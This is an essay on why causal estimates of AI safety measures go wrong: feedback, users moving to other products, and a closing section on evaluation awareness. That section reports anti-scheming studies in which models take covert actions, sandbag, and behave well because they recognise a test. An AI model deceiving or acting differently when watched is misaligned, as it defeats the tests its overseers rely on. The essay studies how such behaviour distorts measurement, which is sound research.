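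Suppose our developer announces that the filter will stay five points stricter for good, at 19.3. Under the old coefficient of −2, harm should fall by ten, from 71.4 to 61.4. But users who used to give up after a refusal now know that the filter will not relax, so they learn to reword their requests. If each point of strictness now prevents 1.5 harmful answers instead of 2, harm will be 100 − 1.5 × 19.3, or about 71. The five extra points will barely reduce harm, even though −2 was an accurate estimate for the period it came from.

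Lucas thought economists could estimate the effects of tax rules well if the rules were stable and well understood, because people's expectations would match them. He was much more pessimistic about one-off measures, where an analyst would have to guess what people thought the government would do next. By this reasoning, the effect of an age limit that has been law for years should be easier to generalise to other periods than the effect of a filter whose behaviour users are still working out.

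### Testing for invariance

A relationship is invariant if it stays the same when policy changes. Heckman and Pinto trace the idea to Ragnar Frisch, who called it autonomy in 1938. Invariance only makes sense relative to some set of changes. The −2 might stay the same under a brief one-point change in strictness but not under a permanent five-point one.

Econometricians have a more formal version of this. Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979), in *Exogeneity*, call a variable exogenous for a given purpose if analysts can take its values as given without losing relevant information. Their definitions, in the version they published in 1983, start by splitting the joint probability of H and S in two:

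p(H, S) = p(H | S; λ₁) × p(S; λ₂).

Here λ₁ is the set of numbers describing how harm varies with strictness, and λ₂ is the set describing how the developer chooses strictness. S is weakly exogenous if λ₁ is enough to work out the effect we care about and knowing λ₂ would add no information about λ₁. It is super exogenous if λ₁ also stays the same when λ₂ changes. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) applies these concepts to policy and explains their implications for the Lucas critique. If S is super exogenous for some range of policy changes, the critique does not apply within that range.

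Analysts can therefore test the critique. They first model S on its own and look for dates when the developer changed how it sets the filter. They then check whether the relationship between H and S changed on the same dates. If the developer's behaviour changed a lot but the relationship did not, that is good evidence that the relationship is invariant. In some versions of the test, analysts find the dates automatically by giving each week its own indicator in the model of S and keeping the indicators that help to explain S. They then check whether those indicators also help to explain H.

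S would fail this test in our example even if users never changed their behaviour. The regression slope is zero only because of the particular way the developer reacts to harm. If the developer stopped reacting, the slope would become −2. If the developer kept reacting but also began to vary the filter more widely for other reasons, so that the variance of v rose to 4, the slope would become −1.36. An analyst might wrongly attribute either change in the slope to users adapting, when only the developer's behaviour had changed.

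A better check is to estimate the effect with the instrument before and after the policy change. If the estimate is −2 both times, the mechanism is probably stable. If it is −2 and then −1.5, users or the model have changed. An analyst who missed such a change halfway through a study and pooled all the weeks would get about −1.74, which was not the effect in either half.

Both tests rely on past changes in the developer's policy, so neither can be run if the policy has never changed. Even if a relationship held through several small changes, it could still break down after a large one.

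### Changes too ordinary to notice

Leeper and Zha's *Modest policy interventions* (2003) offers a partial reply to Lucas. They argue that many policy changes look so much like normal variation that people have no reason to revise their beliefs about the policy regime. They split the total effect of a change into a direct effect, which is the effect when those beliefs stay fixed, and an expectations-formation effect, which arises when they shift. If the expectations-formation effect is small, a model with fixed coefficients will forecast reasonably well.

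In Leeper and Zha's theoretical model, a central bank switches at random between slow and fast growth of the money supply. People can't see which regime is in force, so they infer it from how fast the money supply has been growing. Leeper and Zha judge whether an intervention is modest by dividing its direct effect by the normal standard deviation of such effects. A result near ±2 or further from zero is a warning that people may conclude the regime has changed.

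One comparison involves two interventions with the same total size. The first adds two-thirds of a standard deviation to money growth every month for four years, and the second adds eight standard deviations a month for four months. By the end of the four-year intervention, the public's confidence that the slow-growth regime is still in force has dropped from 98% to 4%, and the change in expectations has cancelled almost all of the gain in output. The four-month intervention convinces people almost immediately that the regime has changed, but they change their minds once it stops, and after four years it has had very little effect through expectations. So a small change isn't necessarily safe, because people will work out what is going on if it lasts long enough.

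Modest changes can still matter. Leeper and Zha estimated what would have happened if the US Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate to 8.70% in October 1990 and to 8.95% for the next three months. This intervention counts as modest, but it would have raised the estimated chance of a recession in 1991 to 53%, compared with 27% on the path the Fed followed. Holding the rate at 8.20% for four years would have been far from modest, with a statistic of about −7 for output.

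A developer could use the same idea by making a filter slightly stricter or laxer at random for a few days at a time. Users probably wouldn't notice, so the developer would learn how the filter affects people whose expectations had not changed.

However, the estimate may not hold for a large change. Harrison (2014), writing about central banks' announcements of future policy, says that estimates are reliable only if the intervention is unlikely to make people revise their beliefs about how policy works. This is a serious restriction for safety measures, because a new age limit or legal duty is public and people will almost certainly notice it.

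It also matters for judging the past, because people usually want to know whether the whole filter worked, not whether its last point of strictness did. With an average strictness of 14.3, a coefficient of −2 implies that the filter prevents about 28.6 harmful answers a week. This estimate multiplies an effect measured for small changes by 14.3, so it assumes that users with no filter would behave like users with a slightly laxer one. If an unfiltered chatbot would attract abusers who currently stay away, 28.6 is too low.

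Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, still regard forecasts based on surprise policy changes as sensible only for modest interventions over short periods. They also describe newer methods, by McKay and Wolf and by Barnichon and Mesters, that are robust to the Lucas critique in a large class of linear models. These methods require the researcher to estimate how people respond to several distinct kinds of policy shock, including news about future policy. For a filter, this might mean measuring how users respond to an unannounced change today and to an announcement of a change next month, then combining the two. I expect the assumption of linearity to be the weak point, because a user who has learned a jailbreak can use it as often as they like.

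### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Machine learning researchers call reflexive predictions "performative". *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video service that predicts someone will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes that person more likely to watch it.

Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the data that arise once that model is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whatever θ is. If it isn't, the average error of a new model θ that replaces an old model φ has two parts:

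Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on the data people produce now. The bracket is the change in error caused by people's responses to the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term "learning" and reducing the bracket "steering". A classifier that decides which requests to block could therefore seem to improve because it drove away the users whose requests it misjudged.

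They also show that if people respond weakly enough and the error function is well behaved, a company that keeps retraining its model on new data will arrive at a stable model, which is the best one for the data it produces. A different model might still do better once people had responded to it, but the company couldn't tell this from its data.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when existing records can reveal a prediction's own effect. Let X be what the model knows about a person, Ŷ its prediction and Y the outcome. They want to find

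E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. In their main example, a lender charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

A prediction's effect on the outcome is hard to identify when the model always gives the same prediction for the same features, as most models do. Suppose a chatbot company gives each account a risk score, and a higher score means a stricter filter. Let x be the account's number of past violations, and let its weekly harm be 3x − 0.5 × score. If the score is always 2x, harm will always equal 2x. The records would look the same if the score had no effect and harm were simply 2x, or if the score increased harm and harm were x + 0.5 × score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect cannot be identified from such predictions without further assumptions,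 and they give three conditions under which it can.

The simplest way to identify the cause is to vary the predictions at random. If the company adds noise to the scores, accounts with the same history will get different scores, and the company can compare those accounts. The noise has to be wide enough to cover the scores a new model would give.

The effect can also be recovered if the prediction depends on the features in a more complicated way than their direct effect does. If the score were x² instead of 2x, harm would be 3x − 0.5x². An analyst who knew that past violations and the score each had a linear effect on harm could attribute the curve to the score and recover the −0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think this condition is plausible for modern models, which often have far more parameters than they need. But recovering the effect this way requires knowing the shape of the direct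 effect, which an evaluator of a filter may not know.

An analyst can also identify the effect when predictions fall into distinct categories. If the filter applies only to accounts above a cutoff, accounts just above and just below it should be nearly identical apart from the filter, so a sudden drop in harm at the cutoff shows the filter's effect. To extend the result to accounts far from the cutoff, the analyst must assume that the features and the prediction contribute separately to the outcome, so that the filter has the same effect on every account.

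Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions by simulating outcomes for people in US census data. When the predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, including them in the analysis made forecasts for a new model less accurate. When the predictions were more complex, rounded to distinct values, or even slightly noisy, including them made the forecasts about as accurate as if the analyst had trained on data from the new model.

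These results require the company to have recorded its predictions, which companies and researchers often fail to do. They also assume that a prediction about one person does not affect other people, and that predictions do not change the features. The second assumption is doubtful if the features include the text of a request, because users reword requests to get around a filter. Finally, the method assumes that people respond to a given prediction in the same way whichever model produced it. Lucas criticised this kind of invariance assumption, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues accordingly recommend changing models gradually.

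### Is adaptation just part of the effect?

Someone might object that none of this undermines causal inference. If a filter leads users to reword their requests, the rewording is one of the filter's effects, and an evaluator who counts harm afterwards has already included it. Pearl answers Lucas similarly. If a policy I is meant to set X to x′ but also changes other things, the analyst should estimate P(y | do(I)) rather than P(y | do(x′)). An analyst who leaves out the side effects has estimated the wrong quantity, which is not a fault in causal models.

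The objection is right about what "effect" means, but how much it settles depends on what has changed.

If there is feedback but the mechanisms are stable, as in the original example with its constant −2 and 0.2, the objection does not apply because there is no adaptation. The danger is that an analyst will mistake the regression slope of zero for the effect of the filter. An instrument or a record of the developer's rule can solve this, and the estimate will remain usable as long as users and the model keep responding to the filter in the same way.

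A safety measure's effect can still be identified when users adapt during the period under study. Suppose a chatbot would give 100 harmful answers a week without a filter. The filter cuts this to 60 in its first week, but users learn to reword their requests, and by the eighth week the number has risen to 80. The filter prevented 40 harmful answers in the first week and 20 in the eighth. Both figures are correct, and the second rightly includes the effect of users' adaptation. The evaluator only has to say which week each figure describes and whether it includes harm that moved to other products.

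The objection fails if the mechanism changes and someone goes on using the old estimate. Suppose the company cites the figure of 20 a week to justify keeping the filter next year, but by then somebody has released a tool that rewords requests automatically. The figure is still correct for the eighth week, but it is no longer a reliable estimate of the filter's effect. P(y | do(I)) is still the right quantity to estimate, but the old data are not enough to estimate it because nobody has yet observed how users with that tool respond to the filter.

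The Lucas critique is therefore less of a problem for judging a measure after the fact than for forecasting its effects, but how much less depends on the records. To judge a newly installed filter, an evaluator needs to estimate harm without it, and the records from before it was installed come from users who had no filter to adapt to. Their later adaptation affects only the harm that occurs with the filter, which the evaluator can observe. But if the chatbot has had a filter since its launch, all the records come from users who have adapted to the filter, and the evaluator has to estimate how they would have behaved without one. That is the kind of extrapolation Lucas warned about, even though the question is about the past.

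## What happens to the estimate when users move elsewhere or change how they behave?

If users take their requests to another product, the usual estimates can overstate a safety measure's benefit several times over. In the earlier example, chatbots A and B each gave 1,000 harmful answers a week until A's developer installed a filter and A's count fell to 400. If some users refused by A now go to B, and B gives 300 of the harmful answers that A no longer gives, B's count rises to 1,300.

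Suppose again that both chatbots would have stayed at 1,000 harmful answers each without the filter. Their combined total fell from 2,000 to 1,700, so the total effect is −300. The in-scope effect is still −600. A before-and-after comparison of A gives that number, which is correct for A but twice the total effect. Difference-in-differences gives (400 − 1,000) − (1,300 − 1,000) = −900, as does a synthetic control with only B in its pool.

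The −900 estimate counts the 300 displaced answers in the filter's favor twice, once when they disappear from A and again when they make B look worse by comparison, so it isn't a useful measure of the filter's effect.

### A formula for the error

Let D be the in-scope effect and let S be the spillover, which is the change in harm at B that A's filter causes. Suppose that harm at each chatbot would have changed by T anyway. Then

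change at A = D + T

change at B = S + T.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the second line from the first and gives D − S. But the total effect is D + S, so the estimate is off by 2S, or 600 in the example.

Adding the two changes instead gives D + S + 2T, which counts displacement correctly but leaves in the outside trend that difference-in-differences was supposed to remove. With data on only A and B, the analyst can remove the trend or count displacement correctly, but not both. A third chatbot, C, would help if it had the same trend and nobody moved to it from A. Subtracting C's change from each of the other two and adding the results would then give D + S.

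The size of the error depends on the displaced share, d, which is the extra harm elsewhere divided by D, the fall in harm at A. Here d is 300/600, or 0.5. The total effect is (1 − d)D, but difference-in-differences gives (1 + d)D, so the estimate is (1 + d)/(1 − d) times the total effect. That ratio is about 1.2 when d is 0.1, 3 when d is 0.5 and 19 when d is 0.9. When d is 1, the filter doesn't reduce total harm, but difference-in-differences gives a fall twice as large as the one at A.

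The displaced share can exceed 1, because it measures harm and B may be more dangerous than A. If the requests that used to produce 300 harmful answers at A produce 900 at B, B's count rises to 1,900 and total harm goes up by 300. The difference-in-differences estimate would then be −1,500, the largest apparent reduction so far. In this case an alert analyst would notice that the estimate is impossible, because A gave only 1,000 harmful answers before the measure.

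A larger comparison group brings the estimate close to the in-scope effect of −600, but not to the total effect of −300. If the 300 displaced answers spread evenly over ten other chatbots, the average count in the comparison group rises by only 30, and difference-in-differences gives −630. Knowing that displacement made the estimate too large doesn't help much either, because a regulator can conclude only that the filter prevented at most 900 harmful answers. The regulator presumably wants to know that it prevented at least some.

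Users can also stay at A and reword their requests. A's harm count includes the resulting harmful answers unless the new wording gets past the classifier as well as the filter. Suppose the classifier misses 100 harmful answers a week at A, on top of the 400 in A's records. The in-scope effect is then −500 and the total effect is −200, but difference-in-differences still gives −900.

Researchers can avoid some of these errors by following people instead of products. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) studied what happened when OpenAI made web search available to everyone who used ChatGPT. It compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT without logging in with 429 that had used Gemini, Google's chatbot, and never ChatGPT. Web search was a new feature, not a safety measure. But if a filter had led one of the 945 households to switch to Gemini, that household would have stayed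 in the ChatGPT group, and its activity on Gemini would not have been counted in the Gemini group.

### Age checks on adult websites

The best measurements of displacement come from outside AI. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require pornography websites to check that their users are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded in most of these states by blocking everyone, including adults. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open. Pornhub was therefore in the position of chatbot A, and its rivals were in the position of chatbot B.

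*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing data from about 550,000 computers and phones between 2022 and 2024. The devices belonged to a panel run by Comscore, a company that measures web use, and software on each one recorded which sites its owner visited and for how long. Comscore determines a device's location from its owner's registered details, so a device in Texas still counts as Texan when its owner uses a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the device appear to be elsewhere.

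The researchers looked at 15 states, almost all of which Pornhub had blocked by November 2024. For each state, they compared devices there with devices in states that had no block during the same weeks, from 16 weeks before the block to about two months after it. They stacked the 15 comparisons and estimated an average effect. Before the blocks, time on Pornhub followed nearly the same path in both groups of states. The states without a block served the same purpose as chatbot C, because they showed the outside trend and received few of the displaced users.

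Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 biggest adult sites, about 50 were at sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued at restricted sites, and the researchers attribute those hours to VPNs. About 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones, and about 10 ended.

Someone who saw only part of these data could have reached very different conclusions, depending on which part. The table shows the change in weekly time spent in the second month after the block. Brown and colleagues report the figures for Pornhub alone, the top 25 and all adult sites, and the other figures are derived from their estimates.

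| What the analyst measures | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub, with XVideos as the comparison group | −77% |
| Pornhub alone | −54% |
| All restricted sites in the top 25 | −41% |
| XVideos alone | +33% |
| The top 25 sites together | −10% |
| All adult sites | −8% |

The −77% estimate is a real-world version of the −900. Time on Pornhub fell by 0.76 minutes per device per week, and time on XVideos rose by 0.32. An analyst who assumed time on the two sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount would report a fall of 1.08 minutes, which is 77% of the 1.40 minutes people had been spending on Pornhub. Time on all adult sites combined fell by only 0.50 minutes.

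Pornhub's own records would probably have been even more misleading. The site blocks visitors by IP address, so its logs would have recorded almost no visits from a blocked state, even though people in that state were still spending 46% as much time on the site as before.

People stopped spending about 20 of the 100 hours on restricted sites and moved 10 of those to unrestricted ones, so d was about 0.5, as in the invented example. But d is a share of hours, and the laws are meant to reduce harm. If an hour at an unrestricted site did more than twice as much harm as an hour at a restricted one, the laws would have increased total harm even though people spent less time on pornography. The study doesn't measure harm to viewers or anyone else.

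The study has other limitations. The panel contains only adults, although the laws exist to protect children. The researchers found mixed indirect evidence about minors. People aged 18 to 24 gave up a smaller share of their viewing than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing fell more on home computers in households with children than in those without. The software also can't record private browsing, and 87% of the devices were computers, although Pornhub says that 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. The data don't show directly whether a VPN was on, so the 30 hours attributed to VPNs are the viewing time that remained at restricted sites. Some of that time may have been spent on the page announcing the block.

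### The same laws, seen through searches

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied these laws by applying a form of synthetic control to Google Trends data, which shows how popular a search term is in each state. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%.

The 51% fall in searches for Pornhub and the 48.1% rise in searches for XVideos don't cancel out, because the percentages start from different levels. According to the preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), people had searched for Pornhub about three times as often as for XVideos. For every 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos, Pornhub searches fell by 153 and XVideos searches rose by 48. The net fall of 105 is about two-thirds of the fall for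 Pornhub. In the Comscore panel, the net fall in time spent on the two sites was 58% of the fall at Pornhub, so the two studies roughly agree on this point.

The two studies differ on what most people did instead. Lang and colleagues concluded in the preprint that people mainly moved to sites without age checks. In the panel, three times as many hours of use continued through VPNs as moved to other sites. The panel is better evidence here, because the preprint relies on Google Trends, which also locates people by internet address. When someone in Texas turns on a VPN, their searches drop out of the Texas figures and may be counted in a comparison state's. Searches for VPNs also don't show how much people use them, since someone who has installed one has little reason to search for it again.

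The preprint checks whether searches are a good guide to visits. Worldwide, weekly searches for each site correlate with its traffic at 0.81 for XVideos and 0.84 for Pornhub. But using a VPN to appear to be in another place doesn't change the worldwide total, so these correlations don't show that searches in one state still track visits from that state after a block.

Lang and colleagues also ran the analysis in many reasonable ways, producing 3,200 estimates. Those for Pornhub and XVideos had the predicted sign at least 98% of the time, and those for VPNs 80.9% of the time. The exceptions all came from analyses that dated the change from the day a law passed rather than the day it took effect. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on a lucky choice of model, but repeating the analysis can't correct for a weakness in the data, since every estimate used the same searches.

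The search study therefore gives good evidence that interest moved from the restricted site to the alternatives, but weak evidence of how much. The panel can measure how many hours the restricted site lost and the alternatives gained, because it records minutes, covers more than 200,000 adult sites and keeps track of people who use VPNs. However, Google Trends is free and quick, and an evaluator of a chatbot filter may have nothing better.

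Spillovers between states can also make a law look weaker than it is. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-verification services on more than 500 websites in New York, which has no age-verification law. Most seemed to be sites covered by other states' laws. If New York is a comparison state and its residents also face age checks, S is negative and D − S understates the fall. In the chatbot example, if A's filter lowered harm at B by 100, the total effect would be −700, but difference-in-differences would give −500.

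### Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban about four weeks later. Three economics papers studied how the ban affected the amount of work people got done, not whether it improved their privacy. They are still useful here because they reached three different answers.

The first study came out within weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who shared code on the website GitHub. They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose in Italy. They suggested that people lost time finding ways around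 the ban and then worked as before.

The 50% drop was a fragile result. It applied only to software releases (finished versions that other people can download) by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day about 2.4% of these programmers published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

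A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which studied over 36,000 programmers. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though these programmers closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been giving beginners code with faults they couldn't recognise.

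Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, objected that a few days is too short to judge software work. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it, and found that the ban lowered productivity by 6.4%. They also found that ChatGPT helped beginners' productivity most, the opposite of what the 2024 paper found.

The 6.4% figure probably deserves more weight than the 50% figure, which the same researchers have since superseded, but the question about beginners looks open. The studies differ in their time windows, comparison countries and definitions of output. Evaluating a filter over two days, four days and four weeks might well produce similarly conflicting results, especially if users were still working out how to respond.

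Bonabi and colleagues present the 6.4% as the benefit of access to ChatGPT, but it measures that benefit directly only if few people evaded the ban or switched to other tools. They say their checks show that such behaviour made little difference, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in circumvention and describe their own estimates as a lower bound. If half of the programmers who relied on ChatGPT had kept using it without losing any time, a ban that nobody could evade would have lowered productivity by about 12.8%, though 6.4% would still be the right figure for the ban as it happened.

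These results come from a period when ChatGPT was a few months old, and moving between chatbots is probably easier now. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two AI chat services in the previous six months, and 52.9% had used three or more. Someone who already has an account at chatbot B can move there as soon as chatbot A refuses a request.

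### When the harm changes form

In February 2023 the same Italian authority ordered Replika, an AI companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that had previously joined in now replied with a request to change the subject.

An evaluator who counted sexual exchanges on Replika before and after the update would have found a sharp fall and called the measure a success. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) looked at users' distress instead. They collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums about Replika, and used two language models to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral and to label its emotion.

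Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to about 141 afterwards, while positive posts rose from about 24 to about 60. Sadness, fear and surprise became more common than joy, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. To rule out a seasonal pattern, the researchers made the same comparison for 2022. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, a difference of 12 points. They also compared the change with another Replika update in June 2023, after which the share of negative posts fell by 4 points.

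These comparisons are strong evidence that the update upset people, but weaker evidence of how many people suffered or how badly. The number of posts roughly tripled, so many of the later ones may have come from people who would not otherwise have posted, and angry customers are more likely to post than contented ones. A program's "sad" label on a post is also not a diagnosis. The study doesn't measure how many minors the update protected, so it can't show whether total harm rose or fell. It does show that harm can reappear in a form the evaluator wasn't counting, even if no users move elsewhere.

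In late March the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions. An evaluator who began measuring in April would have missed most of the episode.

More recent work suggests that Replika was not an isolated case. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, 15 of them for safety or to comply with rules. For 19 of the 30, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the change, and several of the increases were larger when the change cut off more of what had sustained the relationship.

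This average is probably too high because of how the researchers chose their cases. Unless a companion disappeared completely, they listed a change only if there was a record of users reacting badly to it, so a safety measure that upset nobody would have been left out. The averages also mix safety measures with bankruptcies and ordinary upgrades.

A different problem could make the estimates too low. Do and colleagues used posts from three other forums as a comparison to account for outside events, and one of those forums was about mental health. If people who had lost a companion went to that forum to talk about it, distress would have risen in the comparison posts too, and the estimate would have left out part of the effect as a general change in mood.

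One of the listed changes came from Character.AI, which hosts millions of user-made characters. After lawsuits and public pressure over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, it announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the enforcement as weak because users can easily sign up with a false age.

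Users who give false ages can distort a comparison within a single product. Suppose that accounts registered to minors and accounts registered to adults each produce 100 harmful exchanges a week. The limit reduces the first figure to zero, but some teenagers open new accounts as adults, and 40 of the harmful exchanges continue there. The true fall is 60. A company that used adult accounts as the comparison group would report a fall of 140, because it would add the rise of 40 in adult accounts to the fall of 100 in minors' accounts. A company that looked only at minors' accounts would report a fall of 100, to zero.

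Teenagers also lose things they valued. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported stronger protection for minors but objected to rules that removed emotional and creative support along with sexual content. *Technically Love* (2026) found complaints about filters and talk of moving to other apps across many Reddit forums about AI companions. That is evidence that people move, but none of these studies followed the same users from one chatbot to another, so we can't use them to get a value for d.

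### Displacement is often only partial

The evidence on adult websites suggests that restrictions can work even when some users get around them with VPNs or false ages, or move to other sites. After the blocks, people kept 59% of the time they had spent at restricted sites, moved 21% elsewhere and cut the other 21%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Total time fell even though free, well-known alternatives were one click away. Lang and colleagues also think the laws probably reduced consumption overall. Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Brown and colleagues, agree, having found fewer visits across 24 popular adult sites in separate traffic data.

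Users don't seem to have shifted the time they once spent on adult sites to somewhere worse. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful movement to obscure adult sites outside the top 25. On TikTok, Reddit and Twitter, which carry some pornography, the combined change in time spent was less than half the fall at adult sites. These last estimates are imprecise, but if they are right, pornography viewing would still have fallen even if all the extra time had gone on pornography.

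The effect grew during the study. The fall in time on all adult sites was 0.21 minutes per device per week in the first month and 0.50 in the second. If users were steadily undoing the laws' effect, we would expect the fall to shrink, though two months is a short period and people may have found alternatives later.

Partial displacement makes sense if people differ in how much they want what the measure restricts. Someone who asks a chatbot for something harmful out of curiosity may not bother to ask another one, but someone with a plan will. The share of users who stop can therefore overstate the reduction in harm. Suppose 90 casual users each receive one harmful answer a week and 10 determined users each receive 21, for a total of 300. If a filter makes all the casual users give up and all the determined ones move to another chatbot, 90% of the users stop, but the number of harmful answers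 falls by only 30%.

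## What happens when the model behaves differently because it is being tested?

The model, like its users, can respond to a safety measure. If the measure retrains the model, developers usually judge it by giving the old and new versions the same tests, in which the model has a chance to lie, cheat or break a rule. A lower rate of misconduct suggests that the training worked, but it could also mean that the new version is better at recognising tests and behaves well only when it recognises one. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it.

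### Two paths from training to a test score

Training can lower the rate of misconduct on a test along two paths:

training → conduct in general → test score

training → recognition of tests → conduct during tests → test score.

Only the first path reduces harm once the model is in use. To see how a score mixes them, let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, m₁ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and m₀ its rate in the runs that it takes for real. The score is then

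a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀.

Ordinary use contains no tests for the model to recognise. If situations in ordinary use are otherwise like those in the tests, and the model doesn't mistake them for tests, its rate of misconduct in ordinary use is m₀.

Suppose the old model recognises 10% of tests, and misbehaves in 5% of those and 20% of the rest. It then misbehaves in 18.5% of tests overall. After retraining, this rate falls to 9.5%, which either of two changes could fully explain. The model may still recognise 10% of tests but now misbehave in only 10% of those it doesn't recognise, in which case the training has halved misconduct in real use. Or it may behave as before but now recognise 70% of tests, in which case the training has not reduced misconduct in real use.

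This is a failure of steady measurement, like the update that made a classifier miss more harmful answers. A company can check a classifier by having people reread a sample of the answers. Rereading test transcripts helps less here, because the model did behave well in them. Randomly assigning the training to only some agent runs would not separate the two paths either, because both begin with the training.

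### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, encountered this problem in a joint study. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to have the goals that developers intended while secretly pursuing others. The study counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

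The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbade covert action and deception, and required the model to report any breach. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that other people had built independently of the training, covering more than 180 test environments. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

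The models o3 and o4-mini write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can search this text, known as the chain of thought, for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that after anti-scheming training, the share of runs with such remarks rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. In a separate training run that aimed only to improve capabilities, it rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Awareness of being tested can therefore grow between two versions of a model even if nobody has tried to make the model safer.

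A model's remark that it is being tested doesn't show that this belief changed its behavior. In one test, researchers asked o3 to grade a record of itself deliberately underperforming, and told it that it would not be released if the underperformance was discovered. It sometimes graded honestly only because it had correctly inferred that this was a test of its alignment. In other runs, models guessed the purpose of the test and misbehaved anyway. Models also often guessed the purpose incorrectly.

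To find out whether awareness of testing changes behavior, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested, and less common when they inserted them. This is an intervention in the do-operator's sense, and it is good evidence that the second path exists. But we can't tell from the direction of the effect how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% came along that path. The experiment could also understate the effect, because deleting a remark may not remove whatever led the model to make it.

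The training made less difference in conversations that resembled ChatGPT's real traffic. Deception there fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% drop, compared with a 97% drop for o3 on the 26 evaluations. We would expect a smaller gain if the model recognised realistic conversations as tests less often. OpenAI suggests awareness of being tested as one possible explanation, but warns that the two sets of figures come from different methods. The conversations also tested for different faults, such as claiming to have improved a user's code without having done so, and the training may have been less effective at preventing those.

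The improvement, whatever its size, did not fully carry over to a later version of the model. After more training on skills such as coding, o4-mini's rate of covert action rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%.

### How much misconduct could awareness hide?

Researchers can use a model's remarks about being tested to set an upper limit on hidden misconduct. Suppose that o3 mentioned every test it recognised, and that the figures for awareness and covert action came from the same runs. On these assumptions, o3 recognised 4.5% of the tests after training, and in the other 95.5% it acted as it would have in a real situation. At worst, it would have acted covertly in all the recognised tests if it had thought they were real. Adding this 4.5% to the 0.4% of tests in which it did act covertly gives a true rate of at most 4.9% in these scenarios.

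Even 4.9% would be a large improvement on 13%. The same calculation for o4-mini gives a ceiling of 5.8%, compared with its old rate of 8.7%. The worst case is also unlikely. If o3 would have acted covertly at its old rate of 13% in the runs it recognised as tests, its true rate would be about 1%, only 0.6 percentage points above the measured rate. This estimate may be too low, though, because the scenarios that look most like tests probably offer the most blatant opportunities for misconduct.

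Either assumption could be wrong. Apollo Research's awareness figures cover all the evaluations it tried, which may not be the same runs that produced the 0.4%. More importantly, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and without a limit on how often that happens, there is no useful ceiling. If o3 silently recognised another 8.1% of the tests, for example, the ceiling would rise to 13%, and the scores would no longer be evidence that the training had any effect.

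The highest possible true rate also rises as models mention tests more often. The late version in the capabilities training mentioned them in 20.6% of runs, so a model like it could have a perfect score of zero and a true rate of 20.6%.

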